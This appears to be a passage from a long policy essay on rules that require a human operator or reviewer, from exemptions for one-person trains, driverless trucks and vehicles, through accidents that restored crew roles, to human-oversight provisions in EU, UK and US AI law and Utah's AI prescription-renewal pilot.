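Federal law does not require a human in a self-driving car, and Congress has mostly left the question to the states. The AMERICA DRIVES Act, introduced in the House in 2025, would let driverless trucks cross state lines and would override state laws that require a person on board. The railroad regulator tried to give railroads similar relief in 2019 by stopping states from setting crew sizes, but it failed. In July 2026 Representative Kevin Mullin, a California Democrat, introduced a narrower bill to keep robotaxis from obstructing emergency crews, according to ABC7 San Francisco's *New federal bill introduced by Bay Area lawmaker targets robotaxis* (2026). Markey said in March that he was working on a bill to restrict remote operators. The AMERICA DRIVES Act and Mullin's bill face the same January deadline as the rail crew bills.

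## Exemptions and proof of equal safety

A company that cannot get a mandate repealed may still get permission not to follow it. If a regulator gives that permission often enough, the mandate stops mattering even though its wording stays the same. The Federal Railroad Administration requires at least two crew members on each train, but its rule has many exceptions. Under some safety conditions, one person can run a train that is loading at a mine, a helper locomotive that pushes other trains uphill, or a maintenance train of up to 4,000 tons. Small and mid-sized railroads, including about 600 in the smallest class, can also start new one-person operations after sending the agency a written notice, as long as the trains don't carry the most dangerous cargoes. The agency does not have to approve the notice, and the public has no right to comment on it.

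Other rules depend on a human without saying so. The Federal Railroad Administration's *Train Crew Size Safety Requirements (New Technology and Automated Operations)* acknowledges that the agency wrote its regulations assuming a person would run the train, though they do not explicitly require a human operator. A driverless machine can break such a rule even though nobody decided that the activity needed a human.

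### The legal tests

Most safety exemptions require some showing of equal safety, but the tests differ in strictness and in who can object.

| Permission | Who applies | What they must show | Who may comment | When it ends |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equivalent level of safety for an aircraft design (14 CFR 21.21) | Manufacturer | Other features make up for the provision the design does not meet | No public comment required | No end date |
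| Aviation exemption (14 CFR Part 11) | Anyone the rule covers | Public interest, and no loss of safety | Usually anyone | On the date set in the exemption |
| One-person train (49 CFR 218.135) | Railroad | As safe as a two-person crew, or safer | Anyone, for up to 60 days | No end date, but the FRA can reopen it |
| Maritime equivalent (safety convention, chapter I, regulation 5) | Shipowner, to the flag state | At least as effective as what the convention requires | No public comment required | No end date |
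| Vehicle exemption (49 CFR Part 555) | Manufacturer | Public interest, and usually equal safety | Anyone | After two or three years, unless renewed |
| Truck exemption (49 U.S.C. 31315) | Company or group the rule covers | Likely to be at least as safe | Anyone | After up to five years, unless renewed |

The aviation finding of equivalent safety is one of the least public findings of its kind. The FAA makes it while working with the manufacturer to certify an aircraft, and it covers only the aircraft's design. The two-pilot rule is an operating rule, so an airline that wanted to fly with one pilot would need an exemption, and the public could normally comment on the request.

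At sea, the flag state can accept a substitute without holding a trial, because the rule allows it to decide after a trial "or otherwise". It must report its decision to the IMO, and other governments learn the details from the IMO only after that. Shipowners choose their flag state, so they can also choose which government judges their substitutes.

An approval for one-person trains applies to a particular railroad. In guidance cited by the Eleventh Circuit, the FRA warns anyone buying a railroad not to presume that the approval comes with it. A railroad must submit a new or updated risk assessment at least 60 days before making any change to the operation that may affect safety, and must wait for permission.

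### The two rail petitions of 2026

On April 14, 2026, the Federal Railroad Administration published two notices, both titled *Petitions for Special Approval of One-Person Train Crew Operations*, about small railroads in the Southeast. One announced First Coast Railroad's petition to run one-person trains on its Fernandina and Kingsland Subdivisions, near the coast where Florida meets Georgia. The other announced a similar petition from Georgia Central Railway for its Macon and Savannah Subdivisions, a line that is 211 miles long, according to the Brotherhood of Locomotive Engineers and Trainmen. Both railroads belong to Genesee & Wyoming, which owns more than a hundred railroads.

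The FRA aims to decide a petition within 120 days of receiving it. First Coast's letter was already 341 days old when the agency published the notice, and Georgia Central's was 158 days old. The agency then gave the public 30 days to comment, half the 60 days set by its own rule, and did not plan a hearing.

Both railroads proposed to move the conductor from the locomotive to a road vehicle that would follow the train. The conductor would still protect road crossings and deal with misaligned switches. The FRA counts someone as a second crew member only if they ride on the train, apart from short periods on the ground, so the railroads needed its permission. An alerter would stop the train if the engineer passed out, and the trains would carry no hazardous materials.

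It is unclear why the railroads petitioned, since small railroads without dangerous cargo can normally just send a notice. They may have wanted a formal finding that a conductor in a truck is as safe as one in the cab, which Genesee & Wyoming could cite for its other lines.

The unions objected to nearly every part of the plan. In *FRA Should Reject First Coast Railroad’s Petition for One Person Train Crew* (2026), the Transportation Trades Department, a federation of 39 unions, asks what the railroad would gain if the conductor has to stay close to the train anyway. A conductor who follows one train earns the same wage, and the railroad also has to pay for the truck. The railroad would save a lot only if one conductor served several trains, but that conductor could not stay close to all of them.

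In *Serious concerns raised as two short lines petition*, the conductors' union SMART-TD points out that the railroads never defined "close proximity". It asks what happens when traffic, bad weather or a breakdown delays the truck, and how FRA inspectors could check. It also worries about conductors using the radio while driving.

FRA rules require a dispatcher to confirm that the train has stopped before radioing a mandatory instruction to a lone engineer. The railroad must also state its expected response times for events such as a derailment, a blocked crossing or an ill engineer. But the railroad chooses those times, so they protect the public only if the FRA scrutinizes them or sets its own limits as a condition of approval.

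The federation also argues that an alerter cannot give first aid or call for help. A conductor in a truck could do both, though later than one in the cab. The Transportation Trades Department's *Georgia Central Petition for One Person Train Crew Operations TTD Comments* (2026) adds that other trains on the line carry hazardous materials, so a collision could release them even if the one-person train carried none. This is a reason to look at all the traffic on a line, which the FRA requires petitions to describe.

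Both petitions were still undecided when the comment period closed on May 14. A petition stays pending if the FRA has not decided it within 120 days, and the railroad cannot start the operation without FRA approval, so the mandate continues to apply during any delay.

### Warning triangles for driverless trucks

When a truck breaks down on a highway, federal rules require its driver to set out three warning devices, usually reflective triangles, within ten minutes. On a divided highway, the farthest goes about 200 feet behind the truck. A driverless truck has nobody to set them out, so the rule in effect required a human.

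In January 2023 Waymo, which was then also developing trucks, and Aurora asked the Federal Motor Carrier Safety Administration, the US truck safety regulator, to let them use flashing beacons on the cab instead of warning triangles. The agency refused in December 2024 because the companies had not shown that beacons would be as safe. Beacons are less effective when a truck stops just past a bend or the top of a hill, because they stay with the truck, while a driver can put a triangle up to 500 feet back, where approaching traffic will see it in time.

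The companies could not easily prove that beacons were as safe as triangles, because nobody had good data on the triangles either. The agency itself was planning to study whether triangles work, since crash records did not show this. Triangles also carry a risk that beacons avoid, because a person has to walk along a busy highway to place them.

Aurora sued in January 2025. That October, under a new administration, the agency gave it a three-month waiver, which federal law allows without public comment. The evidence probably changed little in ten months, so politics is the more likely explanation for the waiver.

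### Vehicles without driver controls

Federal car safety standards have traditionally assumed a driver, for example by requiring mirrors and a brake pedal. Waymo avoided conflict with these standards by using cars that still have a steering wheel and pedals. A manufacturer that wants to leave them out can apply for a Part 555 exemption from the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal vehicle safety regulator. Most of these exemptions are limited to 2,500 vehicles a year, or about one in every 6,400 new vehicles sold in the United States.

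The first driverless vehicle to get an exemption was a small electric delivery vehicle made by Nuro, with no room for people. In February 2020 NHTSA let Nuro build up to 5,000 over two years without mirrors or an ordinary windshield. Nuro applied under a provision for low-emission vehicles, which requires only that the exemption not "unreasonably" lower safety, so an electric driverless car can qualify without proving equal safety. The weaker test mattered little in Nuro's case, because mirrors are useless without a driver and the company built far fewer than 5,000 vehicles.

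General Motors asked NHTSA in 2022 to exempt the Origin, a robotaxi with no steering wheel. The agency had still not decided when the company dropped the vehicle in 2024. NHTSA also rewrote its crash protection standards in 2022 so that they no longer assumed every vehicle had driver controls. Unlike an exemption, a rewritten standard has no cap on the number of vehicles and no end date, so it can change more.

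### How many safe trips prove safety

If the chance of an accident on each trip is *p*, the chance of no accidents in *n* trips is (1 − *p*)ⁿ, or roughly e^(−*np*) when *p* is small. This falls to 5 percent when *np* is about 3, so after *n* trips without an accident, we can be 95 percent confident that the accident rate is below 3/*n*. The calculation assumes that the risk is the same on every trip and that trips do not affect one another.

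Showing a rate below one accident per million departures takes 3 million departures without an accident. Showing a rate below one per ten million takes 30 million, which is about three years of flying by all US airlines together. If one accident occurs, the upper limit on the rate rises from 3/*n* to about 4.7/*n*, where *n* is the number of departures, so the first target would take about 4.7 million departures.

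Small railroads face the same difficulty. A small railroad would need to run about 2.2 million train miles without a human-error accident to show that its rate was no higher than the national rate in 2022. If Georgia Central ran one round trip a day over its whole line, it would take more than 14 years to cover that distance.

Even a very safe operation can fail the test. If the usual crew had one accident per million departures and a smaller crew had half that rate, the smaller crew would still have only a 22 percent chance of completing 3 million departures without an accident.

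### Why the burden of proof decides the result

Suppose the usual crew has one accident per million departures, and airlines try a smaller crew for a million departures. If supporters of the smaller crew must prove it is as safe, they fail even with no accidents, because that record shows with 95 percent confidence only that the rate is below three per million. If defenders of the usual crew must prove that the smaller crew is less safe, they need at least four accidents to show it with the same confidence. Even if the smaller crew doubled the risk, the chance of four or more accidents would be only 14 percent. Each side would probably lose if it had to prove its case, so the outcome depends largely on which side has the burden of proof.

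This helps explain why inconclusive evidence favored the smaller cockpit crew in 1981 but not in 2025, and why the FRA could reach opposite decisions on train crews within five years.

In court, the railroads called the "as safe or safer" test "virtually impossible to satisfy" and predicted that the FRA would always find some fault with their data. The Eleventh Circuit dismissed this as speculation. The railroads would be right if the FRA demanded statistical proof, but a petitioner may assess the risks "quantitatively or qualitatively, or both". Officials have to judge whether the safeguards make up for the missing crew member, and their judgment is hard to disprove. Whoever runs the agency therefore has a lot of discretion, and a lenient administrator could approve a petition that a strict one would refuse under the same rule.

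Regulators can partly avoid the statistical problem by counting events that happen more often than accidents. If crews normally lose radio contact once in every 1,000 trips, 3,000 trips without a loss would be enough to show that one-person trains lose contact no more often. But a railroad could have excellent radios and still be slow to help an injured engineer, so such figures are useful only for the risks they track.

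### Whether exemptions erode mandates

The record is mixed, partly because regulators often refuse exemptions. FreightWaves' *Feds OK automation, say railroads can make fewer visual track safety checks* reports that the FRA under Amit Bose, who led it during the Biden administration, turned down requests from BNSF, Union Pacific and Norfolk Southern to expand their use of automated track inspection. But a refusal does not always keep the human useful, as the example of the flight engineer in the DC-6's jump seat shows.

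The refusal on track inspection did not last. After the Association of American Railroads applied in April 2025, the FRA approved a five-year waiver that lets railroads cut visual inspections from two a week to one. In return, they must run automated inspections of the same main tracks and sidings at least monthly, report the results every month, and report any derailment on those tracks within 24 hours.

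FreightWaves quotes SMART-TD's safety director, Jared Cassity, who objected that railroads could already use automated inspection as much as they liked, so the waiver's real purpose was to cut labor. He is right that railroads did not need permission to add machines, but the FRA cannot learn whether one visual inspection a week is enough unless some railroads try it. The waiver would be a better experiment if similar tracks kept two visual inspections a week and had the same automated ones, because otherwise it is hard to separate the effect of adding automated inspections from the effect of cutting visual ones.

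An end date forces someone to reconsider an exemption, but it doesn't necessarily restore the requirement for a human. Most states that issued emergency orders allowing remote notarization later passed permanent laws allowing it, and New Jersey followed its waiver for advanced practice nurses with a narrower permanent law. By then many people had got used to working without the requirement, and some had seen little obvious harm.

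Other exemptions exist mainly to produce evidence. In August 2023 Georgia Central and a sister railroad asked the Federal Railroad Administration to suspend some safety rules temporarily so they could test battery-electric rail vehicles that move without a locomotive, according to the agency's *Announcement of public hearing and extension of comment period*. The agency held a public hearing and later approved the test program, according to its *Program Approval*.

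Exemptions for a whole class of users, like Parliament's for light vehicles in 1896, have weakened mandates more than exemptions for a single company. The FRA's notice procedure could have a similar effect among small railroads, and it gives the agency less information than special approval does. Railroads that only send a notice are exempt from the annual safety report that railroads with special approval must file on their one-person trains. That report covers accidents, train miles, and every unexpected loss of contact with a lone engineer. A petition for special approval must also include up to five years of accident data from the same line with a larger crew, so the FRA can compare the two crew sizes.

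## Accidents that restored or preserved a human role

Exemptions usually weaken a mandate gradually, but a disaster can restore a human role within days. The sinking of the Titanic led to continuous radio watches at sea, and the air crashes of 1947 led to the flight engineer rule. Five more recent accidents had less consistent results.

| Accident | Deaths | Who was on duty | What followed | How soon | Status in late 2026 |
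|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chatsworth, California, September 12, 2008 | 25 | Engineer alone in the cab | A law requiring automatic train control | 34 days | In force |
| Lac-Mégantic, Quebec, July 6, 2013 | 47 | Nobody, as the lone engineer had parked the train and left | Two people on trains with tank cars of dangerous goods | 17 days | In force |
| Germanwings, French Alps, March 24, 2015 | 150 | Copilot alone in the cockpit | Advice to keep two people in the cockpit | 3 days | Relaxed in 2016 |
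| East Palestine, Ohio, February 3, 2023 | 0 | Three people in the cab | A federal two-person rule, proposed before the accident | 14 months | In force |
| Washington, D.C., January 29, 2025 | 67 | One controller covering two positions | More supervisors, and tighter control over combining positions | About two months for the supervisors | FAA policy, not regulation |

### Lac-Mégantic

On the evening of July 5, 2013, the only crew member on an oil train of the Montreal, Maine & Atlantic Railway parked it on a slope at Nantes, Quebec, and went to rest. He had set seven hand brakes but tested them with the locomotives' air brakes still on, so the test could not show whether the hand brakes alone would hold the train. The lead locomotive then caught fire because of a poor repair, according to the Transportation Safety Board of Canada's *Lac-Mégantic runaway train and derailment investigation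 summary*. After firefighters shut the locomotive down, air slowly leaked out of the brakes. Just before 1 a.m. the train began to roll. It derailed in the center of Lac-Mégantic, where burning oil killed 47 people.

It is unclear whether a second crew member would have prevented the disaster. The Transportation Safety Board of Canada's *Investigation findings in the July 2013 rail accident in Lac-Mégantic, Quebec* (2014) lists 18 causes and contributing factors, and the one-person crew is not among them. Investigators could not determine whether crew size contributed to the train being poorly secured.

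They did find that the railway's two-person crews consistently set at least the company's minimum number of hand brakes, while some engineers working alone admitted setting fewer. But the minimum for this train was only nine. The train began to roll when its total braking force fell to about 146,000 pounds, of which the air brakes supplied 97,400. The seven hand brakes supplied the other 48,600 pounds, about a third, so holding the train without air brakes would have taken about 21. Setting the minimum of nine would not have been enough. A second person could have helped by insisting on a proper brake test, or by objecting to leaving a smoking locomotive running overnight, but both crew members would probably have been in bed when the fire started.

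The Canadian government did not yet know any of this when it issued an emergency directive on July 23 (Railway Gazette). In the directive, Transport Canada (2013) acknowledged that the cause "remains unknown at this time". The directive required at least two qualified people to operate any train with loaded tank cars of dangerous goods. It also barred railways from leaving such trains unattended on main track, a rule that addressed the accident more directly.

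The directive was due to expire on December 31. On December 26, the transport minister approved permanent rules, including one on crew size, according to the Railway Association of Canada's *New Rail Safety Rules*. The government reissued the directive for railways outside the association, *Fire Fighting in Canada* (2014) reported. The two-person rule remains in Transport Canada's *Canadian Rail Operating Rules* (2025), which still allow one-person crews on many other trains.

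In 1996 another Quebec railway began running trains with one person and had a collision on the second day. Investigators found that the smaller crew had contributed to the collision because the railway had not made up for the missing person. The railway resumed one-person trains the next year under 69 conditions, including at least 120 hours of training and devices that detect nearby trains, according to the Transportation Safety Board of Canada's *Railway Investigation Report R13D0054*.

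The strict conditions that resulted from the 1996 collision applied only to the railway involved. The Montreal, Maine & Atlantic considered them unattainable, but it never had to meet them because a 2008 revision of the operating rules let railways run one-person trains without an exemption. Several of its engineers, including the one who parked the oil train, got only a short briefing in a manager's office before working alone.

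### Casselton and the slower American response

The US government also issued an emergency order after Lac-Mégantic, but the order dealt with securing parked trains. The Federal Railroad Administration referred the question of crew size to its advisory committee. On December 30, 2013, while the committee was working, an oil train hit a derailed grain train near Casselton, North Dakota. Nobody died. According to the Eleventh Circuit, a crew of several people took "heroic actions" to keep the oil fire from getting out of control.

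Casselton is in some ways better evidence for larger crews than Lac-Mégantic, because the people on the scene limited the damage. However, it does not show how much one person could have done alone. Canada adopted a two-person rule 17 days after Lac-Mégantic, while the United States took more than ten years.

### Germanwings

On March 24, 2015, the captain of a Germanwings flight from Barcelona to Düsseldorf left the cockpit, and the copilot locked him out and flew the aircraft into a mountain in the French Alps, killing all 150 people on board. French investigators concluded that the copilot acted deliberately while suffering from a mental illness he had hidden from his employer. He could keep the captain out because airlines had installed reinforced, lockable cockpit doors after the September 11 attacks.

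Three days after the Germanwings crash, EASA recommended that airlines always keep two crew members in the cockpit. When one pilot left, a flight attendant would usually step in. Many airlines adopted the practice at once, although the recommendation was not binding. In 2016 EASA revised it to let each airline decide based on its own risk assessment, and in 2017 Germanwings' parent company, Lufthansa, dropped the practice.

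Cost does not explain the change very well, because the flight attendant was already on board. Airlines and pilots' unions argued that the practice kept the cockpit door open longer and made its opening more predictable, which could help a hijacker. They also argued that it gave more people access to the cockpit, and that a flight attendant might not be able to stop a determined pilot. These arguments are reasonable, but pilots so rarely crash airliners on purpose that nobody could test them against accident data.

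The binding rules that the European Union adopted concerned pilots' health. Since 2021 airlines have had to arrange a psychological assessment before a pilot starts flying for them and give pilots access to a support program. The later eMCO proposal would have let airlines leave one pilot alone for hours in cruise, which EASA's original advice would have ruled out if it had been binding.

### East Palestine

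On February 3, 2023, a Norfolk Southern freight train derailed in East Palestine, Ohio. The fire and the later burning of vinyl chloride forced about 2,000 people to leave their homes, but nobody died. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates US transport accidents, found that a wheel bearing had overheated and failed. An engineer, a conductor and a trainee were in the cab, so the accident was not evidence that a one-person crew is dangerous.

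If any missing crew member mattered, it was probably the brakeman who once rode at the back. Security cameras recorded flames under the train about 20 miles before the derailment, and someone watching from a caboose might have noticed them. But legislators focused on the conductor, whose job was then in dispute. Ohio passed a law requiring two-person crews within two months, and members of Congress put a similar requirement into their rail safety bills.

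The derailment probably made the federal rule easier to adopt, but the FRA had proposed it about six months earlier. The Eleventh Circuit's account of the rule's origins starts with Lac-Mégantic and Casselton.

Supporters of two-person crews can cite almost any accident as evidence. In a footnote to the 2024 rule, the Federal Railroad Administration argues that if a second crew member fails to set enough hand brakes and the train runs away, the failure "does not negate the need" for that person. The agency is right that one failure does not make a safeguard useless. But individual accidents are a poor test of the rule if accidents with one-person crews support it and accidents with two-person crews don't count against it.

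### Chatsworth

On September 12, 2008, a Metrolink commuter train passed a red signal in the Chatsworth district of Los Angeles and hit a freight train head-on, killing 25 people. The NTSB found that text messages had distracted the commuter train's engineer, who died in the crash. The conductor was in the passenger cars and could not see the signals ahead.

This crash is a stronger case for a second person in the cab than Lac-Mégantic, because a colleague might have noticed the red signal or objected to the phone use. Metrolink did put a second engineer on some trains soon afterward. Congress instead required positive train control, the automatic braking system, in a law that President Bush signed on October 16, 2008. The NTSB had recommended such technology for many years, and rail safety bills were already moving through Congress.

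Choosing automatic braking made sense because it also guards against mistakes by two-person crews. But railroads took 12 years to finish installing it, and a second person could have started work much sooner. The system also gave railroads an argument for running freight trains with one person.

The FRA combined the two approaches after another crash. On December 1, 2013, a commuter train in New York derailed on a sharp curve, killing four people, after its engineer dozed off. Within a week the agency ordered the railroad, Metro-North, to put a second qualified employee in the cab where trains had to slow sharply, until the railroad had modified its signals to enforce the speed limits automatically.

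### The Washington collision

On January 29, 2025, an Army helicopter and an American Airlines regional jet collided near Reagan National Airport, killing 67 people. One controller was handling helicopters as well as airplanes landing and taking off. About 90 seconds before the collision, he had 12 aircraft on his frequency, according to the NTSB's *Midair Collision over the Potomac River* (2026). With a separate helicopter controller, he would have had seven and the other controller five. He had felt "a little overwhelmed" 10 to 15 minutes earlier and considered asking for the positions to be split, but then a helicopter left the area.

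The tower was below its staffing target, but enough controllers were there that night to work the two positions separately, so a staff shortage does not explain why the supervisor left them combined. *On The NTSB Final Report on the DCA Midair Collision* (Homendy, 2026) describes local rules that normally required separate positions at certain hours but gave the supervisor discretion to combine them. In June 2024 the tower had stopped requiring anyone to record the reason, so investigators could not find out why someone had combined the positions earlier on the day of the collision.

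The supervisor had been working in that role for more than two hours. Controllers' union contract limits how long they work without a break, but it does not cover supervisors. He told investigators there had been only one helicopter at a time, but there had been as many as five.

The NTSB mainly blamed the FAA, which had placed a helicopter route close to a runway approach and relied too much on pilots to see and avoid each other. It also blamed the helicopter crew for failing to keep clear of the jet. It named the high workload of the combined controller positions as another causal factor, so the official link between the accident and the absence of a second person is clearer than in the Lac-Mégantic case. The evidence is still not conclusive, because investigators said only that a separate controller "might" have given the helicopter a better warning, and some controllers thought that combining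 the positions helped by removing the need to coordinate with a colleague.

In April 2025 the FAA announced it would raise the number of supervisors at the DCA tower from six to eight. By January 2026 it had authorized 30 fully certified controllers for the tower, but only 22 were working there and eight were in training. The facility manager must now approve combining the helicopter position with another, according to FOX 5's *FAA revising air traffic control tower staffing rules at DCA*.

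The FAA also gave controllers less to handle. It cut arrivals from 36 an hour to 26, later raising the limit to 30, and kept most helicopters out of the area. Near busy airports, controllers must now use radar to separate helicopters from airplanes instead of relying on pilots to stay apart by sight. The NTSB recommended limits on how long supervisors can work without relief. In May 2026 the FAA said it had addressed several of the board's recommendations and was still evaluating others.

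### Whether the missing person mattered

Some of these accidents restored or preserved a human role even though a missing person was not a plausible cause. Nobody was missing from the cab at East Palestine, and the lack of a flight engineer had caused none of the 1947 crashes. Congress did not require a second person after Chatsworth, where one probably would have mattered. Canada required a second person before it knew whether one would have helped.

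Whether someone already has a remedy seems to matter more. Rail unions had wanted a two-person rule long before East Palestine, and the NTSB had wanted automatic braking long before Chatsworth. Speed matters too, because a government can order companies within days to use existing staff, while new equipment takes years.

Some accidents did little to restore a human role. Emily Jerry's death did not lead Ohio to limit how many technicians a pharmacist could supervise, and the Tempe and Cruise crashes did not bring safety drivers back across the industry.

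### Whether binding law makes the role last

There is more support for the claim that a restored role lasts only if binding law requires it. EASA's advice lasted about 16 months in its original form, while Canada's rule has lasted more than 12 years. The FRA proposed a rule in 2016, after Lac-Mégantic, but withdrew it three years later.

But Canada's rule may also have lasted because it is narrow, letting railways avoid the cost of a second person on any train without tank cars of dangerous goods. EASA's advice had drawbacks, and airlines would probably have asked for changes even if it had been binding. Binding law also does not guarantee that a role will last. The flight engineer rule of 1948 was binding, but within 17 years the FAA had stopped applying it to new aircraft designs.

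A handful of accidents is too few to separate the effect of legal form from the effects of cost and usefulness, especially since these are well known partly because they led to new rules. The Washington tower will provide another test, because its separate helicopter controller depends on an internal FAA policy that the agency could change without a public rulemaking. If the tower still keeps the positions separate in ten years, that will be evidence that a restored role can last without binding law.

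## Human review requirements in AI law

Most older requirements for human operators protected people who were already doing the work, but human oversight requirements for AI usually add a person to a process that software could finish alone. Employers therefore know from the start what the reviewer costs them.

### What the rules demand

| Rule | Key words | When a human must act |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 14 | "effectively overseen by natural persons" | While a high-risk system is in use |
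| EU data protection law (GDPR), Article 22 | No decision "based solely on automated processing" | Before a significant decision, with exceptions |
| California's health insurance law of 2024 | Software "shall not deny, delay, or modify health care services" | Before an insurer refuses care as medically unnecessary |
| Colorado's AI law of 2024 | Appeals must, "if technically feasible, allow for human review" | After a harmful decision, if the person appeals |
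| US Defense Department Directive 3000.09 | "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force" | Not specified |

The AI Act classes AI systems used in hiring, education, credit, policing and some other fields as high-risk. *Article 14* requires the company that builds such a system to design it so that overseers can understand its limits, interpret its output, disregard or reverse that output, and stop the system safely. Overseers must also be able to stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's output. Another article requires the organization using the system to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority.

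Article 14 of the EU AI Act does not generally require anyone to review each decision. The exception is remote biometric identification, such as matching faces in a crowd against a watchlist. Nobody may act on a match until at least two competent people have separately confirmed it, which is the closest thing in the Act to a minimum crew requirement. But police, border and asylum authorities, the most likely users, are exempt where EU or national law considers the two-person rule disproportionate.

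Article 22 of the GDPR has applied since 2018 and covers decisions with legal or similarly significant effects, such as refusing a loan. A company may leave these decisions entirely to software only if the decision is necessary for a contract, a law authorizes it, or the person explicitly consents. In the contract and consent cases, the person can ask for a human to intervene and contest the result.

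The word "solely" leaves a loophole, because a bank could have a clerk approve the software's refusals without reviewing them and then claim that a human had decided. The EU's Court of Justice narrowed the loophole in 2023, in a case about the German credit bureau SCHUFA. The court held that producing a credit score is itself an automated decision if lenders rely heavily on the score.

American laws on medical denials are stricter. In California, only a licensed physician or another competent health professional may decide that care is not medically necessary. Arizona requires an insurer's medical director to review each such denial personally, and Texas bars automated systems from making any part of an adverse decision. Software may still approve a claim without human review. That seems sensible, since a wrong denial can leave a patient without treatment, while the insurer loses money if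 a claim is wrongly approved.

The Pentagon's directive leaves the most to discretion. American officials have said that human judgment does not mean manual control of the weapon, so a commander could comply by deciding once to launch a weapon that then selects its own targets within set limits. The Pentagon can also change the directive without asking Congress, because it is department policy.

### The EU's postponement

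The duties for most high-risk systems were due to begin on August 2, 2026. An amending law, the AI Omnibus, entered into force six days earlier and moved the date to December 2, 2027, according to the National Law Review. For AI built into regulated products such as medical devices and machinery, the date is now August 2, 2028. The law firm Cobalt cites unfinished technical standards and Commission guidelines as a practical reason for the delay.

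The Omnibus delayed Article 14 without changing its wording. The Act generally exempts systems already on the market when its duties begin, unless their design later changes significantly. Companies therefore have 16 more months to release hiring or credit software that may never have to meet Article 14. The FAA also kept its old flight engineer rule for older aircraft designs, but in that case the old rule was the stricter one.

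Enforcement will be hard even after 2027. An inspector can easily check that a stop button exists, but it is harder to check that the person beside it would press it in time. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) contrasts checklists, which are cheap but may miss ineffective oversight, with experiments on real overseers, which are expensive and depend on the setting. Laux and Ruschemeier (2025), in *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, add that the Act makes the builders of AI systems mainly responsible for enabling awareness of automation bias. A builder can put a warning on the screen, but much of the bias comes from workplace conditions that only the employer controls, such as how much time a reviewer has for each case.

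### Britain's change and the proposal for Article 22

Britain kept Article 22 when it left the EU, then replaced it through the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025. Since February 5, 2026, organizations there have been able to make most significant decisions with no human involved, as long as they tell people about the decision and let them comment on it, contest it and obtain human intervention. In *Automated decision-making in a post-DUAA world*, Erskine-Fox describes the change as a move from "ban-with-exceptions" to "allow-with-safeguards". Tighter limits remain for decisions that use sensitive data, such as health records.

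The change replaces review of every case with review on request, which is much cheaper. If an agency makes 100,000 decisions a year, spending five minutes reviewing each one takes about 8,300 hours. If only 3 percent of people ask for a review and each review takes 20 minutes, the total is 1,000 hours. Those people get a more careful review than before, but nobody checks the other 97,000 decisions. That works badly if the people the software treats worst are also the least likely to ask for a review.

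The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), Britain's data protection regulator, sets a demanding standard for what counts as a human decision in its draft guidance, *What does the UK GDPR say about ADM?* (2026). The reviewer must understand the system, consider the relevant data, have authority to change the result, and act before the decision takes effect. Designing the system does not count as human involvement, and neither does spot-checking, because it leaves some decisions unchecked. By that standard, a physician who reads a tenth of a nurse practitioner's charts would not be involved in the other nine-tenths.

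It is unclear how many organizations meet this standard. Government surveys cited in the ICO's *Update to automated decision making guidance* (2026) found that 84 percent of businesses using AI said they checked its outputs, but only 67 percent reported significant checking. Only 1 percent of businesses handling digital personal data, and 10 percent of large ones, said they used fully automated decision-making. The ICO suggests that reported use is low partly because many firms call their systems decision support. Some of those systems probably have a reviewer who seldom changes anything, which means the firm is making automated decisions without admitting it.

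The European Commission proposed a similar but smaller change to Article 22 in November 2025. It kept the three grounds for full automation but rewrote the article as a permission with conditions. The marked-up text in the Council of the EU's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026) would also let an automated decision count as necessary for a contract "regardless of whether" a human could have made it. That clause probably matters more than the new structure. At present, a bank has trouble arguing that automation is necessary when a loan officer could make the decision, and the proposal would remove that obstacle.

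AK Europa (2026), the Brussels office of Austria's Chamber of Labour, objected that the Commission was abandoning a general ban. The digital rights network EDRi also objected, but in its *Assessment of the first draft* (2026) it welcomed an early compromise text that seemed to keep the article's existing structure. But a May draft from the Council of the EU (2026), which represents the member governments, kept the explanation that a company may automate a decision a human could also make.

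White reports in *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus* that EU governments agreed on a negotiating position on October 21, but that the European Parliament had not yet settled its own. The existing Article 22 applies until the two reach a deal.

### American states and calls for human control

Colorado's law was the first broad American statute on the use of AI in decisions about jobs, loans, housing and similar matters. The governor signed it with reservations, and businesses objected to its cost. In 2025 legislators postponed its effective date from February to June 2026, and in 2026 they took up a narrower replacement.

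California's privacy agency narrowed its rules on automated decisions before finalizing them. An early draft covered software that substantially helped a human decide. The final regulations, which companies must follow from January 2027, cover only software that replaces or substantially replaces the human. They don't apply if a person knows how to interpret the output, considers other relevant information and has authority to change the decision. The rules therefore give companies a reason to keep a reviewer, but also to overstate what the reviewer does. The state legislature went further for workers, passing a bill to restrict automated firing and discipline, but Governor Newsom vetoed it in October 2025.

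States have added mandates in other areas. In addition to the laws on insurers, a 2025 Illinois law bars AI from providing therapy on its own and requires a licensed professional to review any treatment plan that AI helps write. These laws benefit organized professions. Physicians' groups supported the insurance laws, and therapists supported the Illinois law. No organized profession gains from the broader laws, and applicants for loans and apartments have no similar organization.

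State AI laws also face federal pressure. In December 2025 President Trump ordered the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge them in court. An executive order cannot repeal a state law by itself, but the threat of a lawsuit may discourage legislators from passing new laws.

On November 30, 2026, nine months after Britain's looser rules on automated decisions took effect, Prime Minister Andy Burnham called on nations to agree that humans must always keep control of AI. The two positions are compatible, because Burnham was mainly worried about AI that improves itself without human direction, and the 2025 act concerns decisions about individuals. An international principle of human control would not bring back human reviewers for decisions such as those on benefits.

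### Utah's prescription pilot

In January 2026 Utah announced that it would let an AI system made by the company Doctronic renew some prescriptions without a clinician approving each one. The pilot is an exemption like those regulators have given railroads and car makers, and Doctronic agreed to its conditions. The AI can renew prescriptions for about 190 common drugs for chronic conditions, excluding controlled substances such as opioids, but it cannot start new prescriptions. Patients pay a few dollars for each renewal.

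Physicians were to review the first 250 renewals in each class of drug before the AI could act alone. This is a meaningful test, but it can detect only fairly common mistakes. If physicians found no errors in 250 renewals, they could conclude with 95 percent confidence only that the error rate was below 1.2 percent, a rate that would produce 12,000 errors in a million renewals. Doctronic also reported that its AI's treatment plans matched those of physicians in 99.2 percent of 500 urgent care cases. That result is encouraging, but planning urgent care is different from renewing prescriptions, and the AI and the physician could both be wrong when they agree.

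The case for the pilot is that many renewals are routine, and patients who cannot get an appointment may stop taking a drug they need. A physician who approves a renewal in a few seconds adds little. The risk is that the AI renews a drug for a patient whose kidneys have begun to fail or who has started another drug, which a physician might have caught by talking to the patient. Doctronic took out malpractice insurance covering the AI, so an injured patient can make a claim, but the AI has no license for a board to revoke.

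### Green's argument

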